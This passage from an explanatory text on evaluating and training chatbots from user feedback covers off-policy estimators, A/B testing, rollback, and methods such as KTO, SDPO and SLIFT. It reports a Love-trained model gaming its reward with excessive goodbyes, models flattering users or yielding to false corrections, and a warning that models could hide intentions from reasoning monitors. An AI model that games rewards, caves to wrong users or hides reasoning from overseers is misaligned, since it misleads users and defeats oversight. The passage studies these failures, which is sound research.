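estimated score = (540 × 1/9 + 80 × 9) / 1,000 = (60 + 720) / 1,000 = 0.78

This method is called inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, because it divides by the propensity, meaning the probability with which the old system made its choice. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the general form, in which a policy π(a | x) is the probability of showing answer *a* to question *x*, and *r* is the user's reaction:

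estimated score of the new policy = average over the log of r × π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

In the refund example, she could have calculated 0.78 from the two approval rates alone. The weights matter when the system's choice depends on the case. Bottou and colleagues use a medical example to show what can go wrong. Doctors treated 350 kidney stone patients with open surgery and 350 with a less invasive procedure. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the alternative in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The alternative looked better overall only because doctors mostly chose it for patients with small stones, who were easier to cure.

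If only stone size influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, we can correct the comparison by weighting each patient by the inverse of the chance that someone with a stone that size would get the treatment they got. The estimated success rates become 83% for surgery and 78% for the alternative, which reverses the raw figures. If the doctors also considered something that nobody wrote down, the weights will be wrong. A developer who wants to use IPS should therefore have her system make some choices at random and record the probabilities as it makes them.

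Statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s, and Bottou and colleagues applied them to a live system, Bing's search ads. An ad needed a minimum score to appear prominently above the search results, and the researchers varied that minimum at random on 22 million result pages over five weeks. From the logged results, they estimated what would have happened with a minimum about 18% lower. During the same period, they used that lower minimum on a separate slice of traffic, and the measured numbers of ads and clicks and the revenue closely matched the estimates. The random variation slightly increased the number of prominent ads and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

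### When the weights get large

IPS is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Each like for reply B adds 0.009 to the estimate, 81 times as much as a like for A. B could easily have received 72 or 88 likes by chance instead of 80, which would have made the estimate 0.71 or 0.85.

The estimate also depends on how many times the bot happened to show B. If it had shown B to 110 people and 88 had liked it, with A's approval rate unchanged, the formula would have given 0.85, even though B was no more popular than before. A common correction divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users, which brings the estimate back to 0.78. Jeunen and Gupta prove that subtracting a well-chosen constant from the reactions does at least as well as this correction once the log is large enough.

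No correction helps much if the old system hardly ever showed B. Suppose it had shown B once in 1,000 times. The result would then depend on the one user who saw B, and would be 0.96 if she liked it and 0.06 if she didn't. If the old system had never shown B, the formula would give 0.06, because the log would contain nothing about the reply that the new system gives nine times in ten.

Bottou and colleagues handle this by dropping the entries with the largest weights and calculating how wrong the estimate could be without them. If most of the uncertainty comes from the dropped entries, collecting more of the same data won't help, and the system has to start showing other things. The risk of a wrong estimate depends on how much the old and new systems' preferences differ. In the simulated tests of *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), IPS's typical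 error exceeded 10% in 8% of settings when those preferences matched, and in 32% when they were opposed.

For a chatbot that writes its own answers, the disagreement is nearly always too large. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, point out that small differences therefore compound. If the new version makes each token of a 300-token answer 1% more likely, that answer's weight is about 20. At 5% per token, the weight is over two million. Most other answers in the log get weights close to zero.

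Landesberg and Narayan tried IPS in their experiment with five versions. It put only 47% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than chance, even after they had evened out the weights and expected it to work. They say this is because the old version seldom wrote the sort of answer that the new ones typically write, and adjusting the weights can't supply reactions to answers that nobody saw. For versions that actually differed from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of the new version. Xiang and colleagues suggest matching answers by meaning instead of exact wording, so that a reaction to an old answer can count towards a similar new one. This reduced the error in their experiments, but it assumes that people react similarly to answers that mean roughly the same thing.

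IPS remains useful for parts of a chatbot that choose from a short list of options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a health coach's choice of tool and conversational style, and leaves the wording of the messages out of the calculation. It also gives extra weight to ratings from the kinds of conversation that users seldom rate. This weighting corrects only for differences between raters and non-raters that the developer has recorded.

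### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Many systems don't record the probability of each choice, and in some that probability would be hard to define. At Meta, for example, several ranking models, an auction and various business rules together decide which ad a person sees. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing weights by training a classifier to guess which version of the system chose a given ad. If the classifier rates an ad as three times as likely to come from the new version as from the old one, the ad gets a weight of 3.

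They then train a second model to predict whether a person will click, and use it to score the ads that each new version would have chosen. Since the predictions may be wrong, they add a correction based on the ads that people really saw:

estimated score = average predicted click rate for the new version's ads + average of weight × (actual click − predicted click) over the logged ads

This estimate is called "doubly robust" because it can be accurate if either the predictions or the weights are good. When the predictions are accurate, the correction is close to zero, so large weights add little error.

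Meta had already run live tests of five new versions, so the researchers could check how often each method picked the version that had done best. In 50 trials on different subsets of the data, the best method picked it 44% of the time, compared with 24% for IPS with estimated weights and the 20% expected from choosing at random.

The versions were almost tied, which helps explain the 44% success rate. The doubly robust estimates were off by about 2% on average, while the estimated gap between the top two versions was only 0.15%, and their order flipped in 24 of the 50 trials. The researchers conclude that a set of candidates this close should go to a live test. They also give a rule for less obvious cases. The developer estimates how often each candidate would choose ads that the log barely covers, and if that share is too large for the loss she is willing to risk, she runs a live test. Developers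 can therefore use logs to discard bad candidates without testing them on users, which is valuable because even a large company can test only a few versions on users at a time.

### How many users a live test needs

An A/B test gives the developer real users' reactions to the new version's answers. It also runs both versions in the same weeks, so a holiday or a news event affects both. Comparing this month with last month can be very misleading. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single ChatGPT model than from one model to the next.

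The main difficulty is the number of users. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule of thumb:

messages needed per arm ≈ 16 × variance / (difference to detect)²

An arm is one of the two groups. The 16 applies to a test with 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size). If a user either gives a reaction, with probability *p*, or doesn't, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

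Suppose users press thumbs-down on 0.1% of messages, and the developer wants to detect a 10% rise, to 0.11%. The difference is 0.0001, so she needs

16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million messages per arm

The test would yield about 1,600 thumbs-downs in one arm and 1,760 in the other. Detecting a 10% rise in a reaction that users give to 10% of messages takes only 14,400 messages per arm. Needing fewer messages is one reason developers like implicit feedback.

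Small services may never get enough reactions to compare two versions. Roughly 2% of questions to NVIDIA's employee chatbot led to a thumbs-down. With that chatbot's traffic, detecting a 10% change in that rate would take a year and a half, and the team would have replaced both versions by then.

A test usually needs more messages than the rule gives, because the rule treats messages as independent. Some people press thumbs-down all the time and most never do, so 20 messages from one user carry less information than one message from each of 20 users. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of just 0.05 between messages from the same user, the developer needs nearly twice as many messages as the rule gives.

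She can also test on fewer users by looking only at the cases in which the versions differ. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, notes that when both versions would do the same thing, the user's reaction adds noise and no information about which is better. If a new router sends 95% of questions to the same expert as the old one, 95% of the traffic in an ordinary A/B test adds only noise. Jeunen weights each reaction by how much the two versions differ in their probability of taking the action the user saw, so questions on which the routers agree get no weight. The developer would then need only about a twentieth of the traffic, if reactions vary about as much on both kinds of question. The reduction is small for two models that word every answer differently.

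### Releasing in stages and going back

Most faults that would embarrass a company cause much more than a 10% change, so the company can look for them with far fewer users. If thumbs-downs double from 0.1% to 0.2% of messages, around 24,000 messages per arm are enough to detect the increase. (The rule of thumb gives 16,000, but it is too low when the two rates are far apart.) A developer can therefore start with a tiny share of users, check for serious faults, and increase the share when she needs to measure smaller differences.

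*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a release of this kind for an AI agent that designs app screens. The developers gave the new version to 1% of users for four days, with another 1% as the comparison, and then raised both groups to 10%. They assigned people by a permanent ID so nobody switched versions between visits. They counted thumbs ratings per 1,000 screens, along with requests to fix or redo the work. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar routine for its chatbot, typically with 10% of users in each arm and a week to read the results.

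If something goes wrong, the developer can roll back, which means putting the old version back into service. This requires keeping the old version ready to run, and it helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger the switch. Otherwise people will argue about whether a day's bad results were due to chance. Their doubts will often be justified, because a team that checks the figures every day will get false alarms more often than the 5% rate the test was designed to allow. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference between identical versions is about 14%. Teams that want to check often should require stronger evidence at each check.

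Rollback also depends on someone noticing the fault. Anthropic took about five weeks to reverse the lower reasoning setting that had made Claude Code seem less intelligent, although changing a setting is easy. Rollback restores only the software, so it doesn't recover a database that an agent deleted or undo what a customer has already done on false advice. Users' reactions to the faulty version also stay in the logs and may be used in the next round of training unless someone removes them.

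### Effects that take longer than the test

Users may react differently to a change in the first week than in the tenth. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) distinguishes a novelty effect, in which people's interest in something new fades, from a primacy effect, in which their interest grows as they get used to it. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives the example of notifications, which users often respond to at first and later ignore or turn off. A test that ends early would exaggerate their benefit.

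A developer can look for a novelty effect by plotting the difference between the versions each day, but a downward trend isn't conclusive, because a test that starts at a weekend can show one too. New people also keep entering the test, so each day's figure mixes first-time users with those who have had the change for weeks. Comparing these two groups directly gives a better estimate of the effect's size.

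Delayed harm, such as a promised refund that never arrives, is harder to detect, because users' reactions may not show it while the test is running. In *SAGE* (2026), a system that writes and tests prompts for a chatbot, each test lasts about 48 hours and measures how many users come back the next day. Such a test can show that a prompt puts people off, but it can't reveal advice that turns out badly a month later. The ChatGPT update that flattered users in April 2025 had passed its A/B test.

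Companies with enough users can run longer tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million people in each group. It measured how often people returned to images they had saved, and clicks on those images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The gain was larger over seven days than on the same day, so a one-day measure would have understated it. Few developers could run such a test for every change, and one that updates its model every five hours could not do so for any. As a compromise, developers can keep a small group on an old version for months and track how other users' results diverge from that group's.

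Even a long test can't measure effects that occur only when everyone has the new version. Bottou and colleagues could split Bing's users into two groups but not its advertisers, who bid for both groups at once and would change their bids only after a full release. Users also change what they ask as a system changes, which changes the data for the next test. This effect of a system on its own data is an instance of performativity.

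### Testing with the signal used in training

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to avoid thumbs-downs and then runs an A/B test that counts thumbs-downs. If the count falls, she learns that the training carried over to users whose reactions it had not used, which often doesn't happen. But she still doesn't know whether the answers got better, because a change that lowers the count without improving the answers would succeed in the test for the same reason it succeeded in training.

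In the previous section's invented chatbot example, fixing half the errors cut thumbs-downs from 13 to 11.5 per 1,000 answers, while softening the wording of unwelcome truths cut them to 4. An A/B test would need about 84,000 answers per arm to detect the real improvement, but only about 1,600 to detect the change in wording. Training has the same bias because it favors the change that moves the count most. Adding users would make the test more precise but wouldn't help it distinguish between the two changes.

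The same applies when a model stands in for the users. Landesberg and Narayan describe a common failure in which a team releases the version that a judge model scores highest, then finds that users hate it because the judge gave high scores to long, elaborate answers. If the team had also trained on that judge's scores, the version would have scored even higher. Meta's reward model can forecast how often live users will press "Love", but an accurate forecast doesn't show whether "Love" means that an answer was good.

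An independent check needs a measure that the training didn't reward. Landesberg and Narayan suggest collecting a few trusted ratings for every new version and comparing them with the corrected judge's predictions. In their experiment, this comparison exposed a version designed to be unhelpful, whose trusted scores were on average 0.31 below the prediction. The comparison would not expose a fault that the trusted rater shares with the judge, which is a real possibility when both are language models.

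OpenAI's misbehaviour graders don't depend on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so they could catch a model that had learned to please people by making things up. They would be much less useful for this if OpenAI trained models to score well on them. Some also rely on reading the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models might learn to hide their intentions there.

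Sometimes a better measure already exists outside the conversation. A company with a refund bot can check its payment records a month later to see whether it sent each refund, including to customers who thanked the bot or never pressed a feedback button.

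## Training on recorded feedback

A developer can also train on a log of user reactions in two main ways. One is to train a second model to predict how users will react, then train the chatbot to give answers that this model predicts users will like. The other is to use the user's next message, which often shows what the answer should have been. The first method can use reactions as simple as an emoji tap, while the second needs written replies, which can show which part of an answer to change.

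### Predicting the reaction

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to attract Love reactions. Meta AI users leave this reaction by holding a finger on a message and choosing a heart. About one message in 1,000 gets one.

The team wanted a reaction that was clearly positive, common enough to train on and linked to long-term satisfaction, though they admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". To check the link, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day share of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and a similar increase in thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds. The team adjusted for first-day usage, but this is still only a correlation. People who like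 chatbots may both leave Love reactions and come back, in which case getting more Love reactions from other users wouldn't make those users stay.

Next they trained a classifier on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a Love reaction or 0 if it didn't. They raised the share of loved replies to 10% so that the classifier would have enough of them to learn from. On new conversations, it scored a randomly chosen loved reply above a randomly chosen other reply 85% of the time.

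Reward models usually learn from two answers to the same question, but here each label came from a different conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by discarding one answer from each pair in a public dataset. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers. A bigger weakness is that the label 0 covers both users who hated the reply and users who read it, got what they needed and moved on.

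For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But nobody had trained those versions to score well on the classifier, and its scores can stop predicting users' reactions once a chatbot is trained to raise them.

### What happened when Meta trained on the prediction

The team trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each answer's score combined a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' comparisons, weighted 0.7, a safety reward, weighted 0.3, and the predicted chance of a Love reaction, weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

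| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is well supported, but the 9.7% rise is less certain because it amounts to about 1,100 hearts against 1,000, with a million prompts in each arm. Han and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%, but they treat every prompt as independent, so the true interval is wider and may include zero.

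They report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to that version's about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Safety violations rose by around an eighth in both. According to the paper's summary, training maintained helpfulness and safety. That is a fair description of the moderate version's helpfulness, but it overstates the aggressive version's helpfulness and the safety of both.

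The most visible fault was saying goodbye too often. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart. The classifier rewarded goodbyes even though they hadn't made those conversations pleasant. The aggressive version overused lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" and, when a user typed gibberish, said goodbye turn after turn. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, and Han and colleagues suggest limiting it by counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is also high.

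Valid refusals also scored badly. People rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request, even when it is right to refuse, so a valid refusal got the same label as a useless answer. The team tried filtering out these examples with a safety classifier, but this hardly helped, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward. More data wouldn't solve the problem, because the reactions come from the users who wanted the harmful answers, and the people protected by the refusals aren't in the conversation to react.

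*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later work on social chatbots, used user reactions more cautiously. Meta built predictors for five reactions, including Love, but used only two, and only to select training examples. One predicted a thumbs-up. The other predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, though users also write again when they have to rephrase a failed question. Annotators' comparisons remained the main reward. Meta found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering and considers their use in reinforcement learning an open question.

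### Training on ratings directly

A developer can also train on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs without building a predictor first. The best-known method is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). They named it after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO the reference point comes from the model as it was before training. For each rated answer, the method computes how much more likely the answer has become:

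r = log (probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

*SLIME* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as follows:

- for an answer that users liked: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))
- for an answer that users disliked: λ_U × σ(β(r − z))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), *z* is a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. Suppose z = 0 and β and both λs are 1. An answer whose probability hasn't changed has a loss of 0.5, whether users liked or disliked it. If its probability doubles, r is 0.69 and σ is 0.67. The loss falls to 0.33 if users liked the answer and rises to 0.67 if they disliked it, so training makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely.

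The two λs let the developer correct for an imbalance between positive and negative ratings. With the 729 thumbs-ups and 495 thumbs-downs from NVIDIA's employees, a weight of 1.47 on each thumbs-down would give the two groups equal influence. In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO performed as well as or better than methods that need pairs of answers. Because KTO doesn't need pairs, it is convenient for product data, where users seldom compare two answers. But KTO treats every rating as accurate, and the λs can't correct for the missing opinions of people who never rate anything.

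### Learning from what the user says next

A chatbot can often fix its answer after a user complains about it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train the model, in a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In distillation, one model learns to imitate another. Here the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see the user's reply. The developer adds that reply to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer. The model then rescores the logged answer token by token, without writing a new one. The training signal for each token is the difference introduced earlier, between its log probability with the reply in the prompt and without it.

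In the example about whether water is wet, the user wanted only YES or NO and the model wrote "YES, water is wet". Suppose that after "YES" the model gave the comma a probability of 0.6, and that this falls to 0.1 once it has read the complaint:

signal = log 0.1 − log 0.6 = −2.30 + 0.51 = −1.79

Training therefore makes the comma less likely, and the lost probability goes to the alternatives, including stopping after "YES".

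To see where this leads, suppose the complaint also raises the probability of stopping from 0.3 to 0.85 and lowers that of everything else from 0.1 to 0.05. Those signals are +1.04 and −0.69. Averaged over what the model would write without the complaint, the signal is

0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.3 × 1.04 + 0.1 × (−0.69) ≈ −0.83

This average is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is at most zero, and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Raising the average signal therefore teaches the model to answer from the start as it would have answered after the complaint.

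The method needs no labels, and it can discount irrelevant replies. When a user got a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero because the new question had nothing to do with the email. When a user asked for a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals.

### How well it worked

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations, which yielded about 50,000 examples. The conversations came from a filtered 3% of WildChat in which users had shown dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The table gives scores before and after training for the two Qwen models, and the last column gives their scores after training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead.

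| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

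After training on the filtered conversations, only Qwen3-4B's score on maths and coding fell by more than 0.1 points. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, gained at most 1.8 points on any test. The researchers think the method works best when the model can reliably interpret a complaint. That would explain why Qwen3-4B, the weaker model, declined on maths and coding, but not why it gained so much on AlpacaEval.

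The gains came from the users' replies. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers, which older OpenAI models had written, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much she really values an answer. They make two assumptions:

- Users choose their replies by how much they gain from them. The probability of a reply after a given answer is proportional to its ordinary probability times e^r, where *r* is the value to the user of that answer followed by that reply.
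- The model interprets a reply by Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the reply is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability that this answer would draw this reply.

Bayes' rule turns the signal for a whole answer into a statement about replies, and the first assumption then brings in the reward:

log P(answer | question, reply) − log P(answer | question) = log P(reply | question, answer) − log P(reply | question) = r − log Z

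The average of *r* over the replies that an answer would draw is the user's reward for that answer, so a higher signal seems to mean a more valuable answer. The researchers acknowledge that people and language models don't behave exactly this way. The argument also has an internal problem, because *Z*, the normalising term that makes the probabilities of the replies add up to 1, depends on the answer and so can't be ignored as a constant could. Suppose one answer is worth 5 units more to the user than another, whatever she says next. The difference then doesn't affect her choice of reply, log *Z* also rises by 5, and the better answer gets no extra credit. SDPO can learn only about preferences that affect what people write, and the benchmark results are better evidence for the method than the theory is.

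### Training on a rewritten answer

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tried a more direct approach at Meta. They had a model sort WildChat users' messages and found that 26.5% tried the same request again with some feedback, while only 1.25% gave praise. For each new attempt, a model rewrote its previous answer using the feedback. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. DPO makes one answer in a pair more likely relative to the other and needs no separate reward model.

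A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones in 52.0% of cases, up from 32.5% before training. But most of that gain didn't depend on the feedback. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing either the feedback or its first attempt, the figure was 46.3%. On AlpacaEval, the score rose from 20.9 to 34.7 without the feedback and to 35.2 with it.

Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Most of the gain from training depended on this filtering: the model improved by 23.4 points on their own user-based test with it, but only 2.5 points without it. Much of what the model learned may therefore have come from the reward model's scores, with users supplying mainly the questions.

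The way they built the data may have weakened the feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by a Llama model. If a user complained that ChatGPT's essay was too short, her complaint now follows a Llama essay that she never saw and that may not have been short.

When users edit an answer, developers don't have to guess what they wanted. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on such edits. When their system makes a suggestion, it records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the correct answer. A larger model trims this to the length of a single suggestion, and a checker removes invalid code and stored passwords.

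Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The AI's share of all the code they wrote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. One possible reason is that the training data also taught the model when to suggest nothing, and withholding doubtful suggestions raises the acceptance rate. The model also learns partly from its own suggestions that people accepted and kept without much checking.

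Developers can combine training on predicted reactions with training on what users say. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning on customers' behaviour improved an agent's recommendations, and token-by-token training on their comments made it better at dealing with their concerns. Using both, with the reinforcement learning first, worked best.

### Changes for everyone and changes for one user

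Meta's Love classifier learns from everyone's reactions pooled together, so whatever it learns affects every user. A developer can use SDPO the same way, by training a model on pooled conversations, or can train the model on one person's conversations. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preference. Training on individual customers would require storing separate weights for each of them, and real customers are less clear about what they want than simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues judged 97% of simulated users' first feedback messages to be fully usable, compared with 50% of real users'.

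Jin and colleagues partly keep users' personal preferences out of the shared weights. They have a model summarise each user's past messages in up to five points, and they add this summary to the prompt during training. The model can then learn to follow such summaries, while each user's preferences stay in a text that the developer uses only for that user. Giving the trained model the summary when it answered raised its personalisation score from 54.6 to 62.5 but lowered its instruction-following score by one point.

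Li and colleagues' own method, SLIFT, sorts the feedback before training. A model splits each message into separate points and checks, for each point, whether an answer to the original request must satisfy it to be fully valid.

- If so, the point is a requirement, such as a factual correction or a length limit that the user had already stated. A small set of added weights, the Generalist, learns it with a version of SDPO and applies it by default.
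- If the point is compatible with the request but a good answer could do without it, it is a refinement. A second set of weights, the Specialist, reads the Generalist's draft and either leaves it alone or suggests a change.
- If the point is unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request, the method learns nothing from it.

By this test, the wish for a vegan pasta recipe is a refinement. The Specialist should suggest it only when something in the new request indicates that the user may want it. The Specialist has no information about who is asking, so the vegan user still depends on a stored note or a personal summary.

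In a sample of real conversations, only 19% of the points were requirements. Another 43% were refinements and 38% were of no use. If this sorting is roughly right, a developer who trains on whole messages is mostly generalising from things that shouldn't change the default. Li and colleagues tested this by varying what went into training:

| Training | Qwen3-8B: IFEval | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval | Ministral3-14B: IFEval | Ministral3-14B: AlpacaEval |
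|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| SDPO on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Requirements and refinements, both as defaults | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Requirements only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Full method | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

For Qwen3-8B, making refinements the default was worse than ignoring them and removed nearly all the benefit of the requirements. For Ministral3-14B, it made little difference. The full method did best with both models, so refinements seem worth learning if the model applies them selectively.

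The second row is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, since Kleine Buening and colleagues found that SDPO improved the same Qwen model on both tests. Li and colleagues used a different sample of conversations and trained weights added to the model. They also ran SDPO as a baseline for their own method, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully. Until someone reruns the two set-ups and compares them directly, it's unclear whether SDPO on whole messages helps or harms.

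The sorting also makes mistakes. A different model checked 500 points from real users that SLIFT had treated as requirements. It classified 422 as requirements and 44 as only refinements, so about one in eleven of the changes meant for everyone may have reflected one user's personal taste.

### When the user is wrong

Suppose a chatbot gives the correct date of a treaty and the user insists that it's wrong. If she had loved a false date instead, Meta's classifier would have counted it as a success. Han and colleagues found the classifier poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the only protection comes from the helpfulness reward, which annotators' judgements shaped. KTO on its own lacks even that. (Training on approval can also teach a model to manipulate the people who give it, a danger that a later section takes up.)

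With SDPO, the outcome depends on how the model responds to the objection. If it keeps the correct date, the signal is small and training changes little. If it changes its answer, the correct date gets a negative signal, and training carries the error into later conversations with all users. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback.

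*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reviews evidence that models often drop a correct answer when challenged, and adds that the effect depends on how much they can write before answering again. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can lead it to correct a real mistake. This is a problem for SDPO, which only rescores the old answer and gives the model no room to reason about whether the user is right.

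Letting the model think about the feedback first may help. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), simply adding feedback to the prompt made training worse when the model had only one attempt at each problem. Having the model first explain what had gone wrong reduced the number of problems it always failed. But that feedback came from the task environment, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection would protect a model from a confident but mistaken user.

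Jin and colleagues tell the rewriting model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but give no such instruction about facts. Their filter would reject a rewrite with the wrong date only if the reward model scored it below the original. Their best evidence that corrections improve reasoning came from simulated users, who were nearly always right because they pointed to mistakes in maths solutions that human annotators had already marked. The code a programmer keeps at Tencent at least has to run, but Dong and colleagues warn that it may be a temporary workaround.

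Training on feedback from users who are right can also cause problems. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on maths problems in which users gave correct answers and the model confirmed them. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. A model trained on a log of mostly sound corrections could learn the same habit.

SLIFT has the most direct safeguard. The model that sorts the feedback receives the original request and one point at a time, without the rest of the argument, and is instructed not to treat a user's demand as evidence that the task required it. It should reject the false date, because a valid answer wouldn't contain it. But the sorting model is the same one that the developer is trying to improve, so it can recognise an error only if it already has the relevant knowledge. Accepting only the corrections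 it can confirm would exclude those it could learn the most from, but training on the rest would sometimes teach it falsehoods. To separate the true corrections from the false ones, the developer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the text of the treaty.

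## Training continuously while the system is in use

By the time a developer has sorted and trained on a log of feedback, she may have replaced the version that users were reacting to. Real-time training shortens this delay. The developer updates the weights from current interactions, deploys the new version within minutes, hours or a day, and uses the reactions to that version for the next update.

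In real-time training, all or nearly all of the data is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the version being updated. A developer who retrains her chatbot every night on the last 90 days of ratings is doing frequent batch retraining instead. She has a new version each morning, but 89 of the 90 days of ratings are reactions to older versions.

An agent can also learn on the job without changes to its weights. The method in *Learning on the Job* (2026) turns feedback into short written insights, which the agent stores and looks up when relevant. Leaving the weights unchanged avoids the need for training infrastructure, the risk that new lessons overwrite old skills, and a new round of evaluation and safety checks for every weight update. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts both approaches as continual learning, and a developer can combine them. For example, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt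 at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

### What fresh data buys

Cursor first trained this way on Tab. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

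0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion when *p* is above that threshold and otherwise show nothing.

To raise the average reward, training uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

direction of the update = average of reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code), over suggestions drawn from π

Here π is the current policy, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make that suggestion more likely. The average is correct only if the suggestions come from π itself. If the last update tripled the probability of some suggestion, the data from before the update contains it only a third as often as it should. A developer could correct for this by reweighting the old data, but the correction factors can become extreme, as they can when old reactions are reused for testing.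 Jackson and colleagues instead collect new reactions after every update. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

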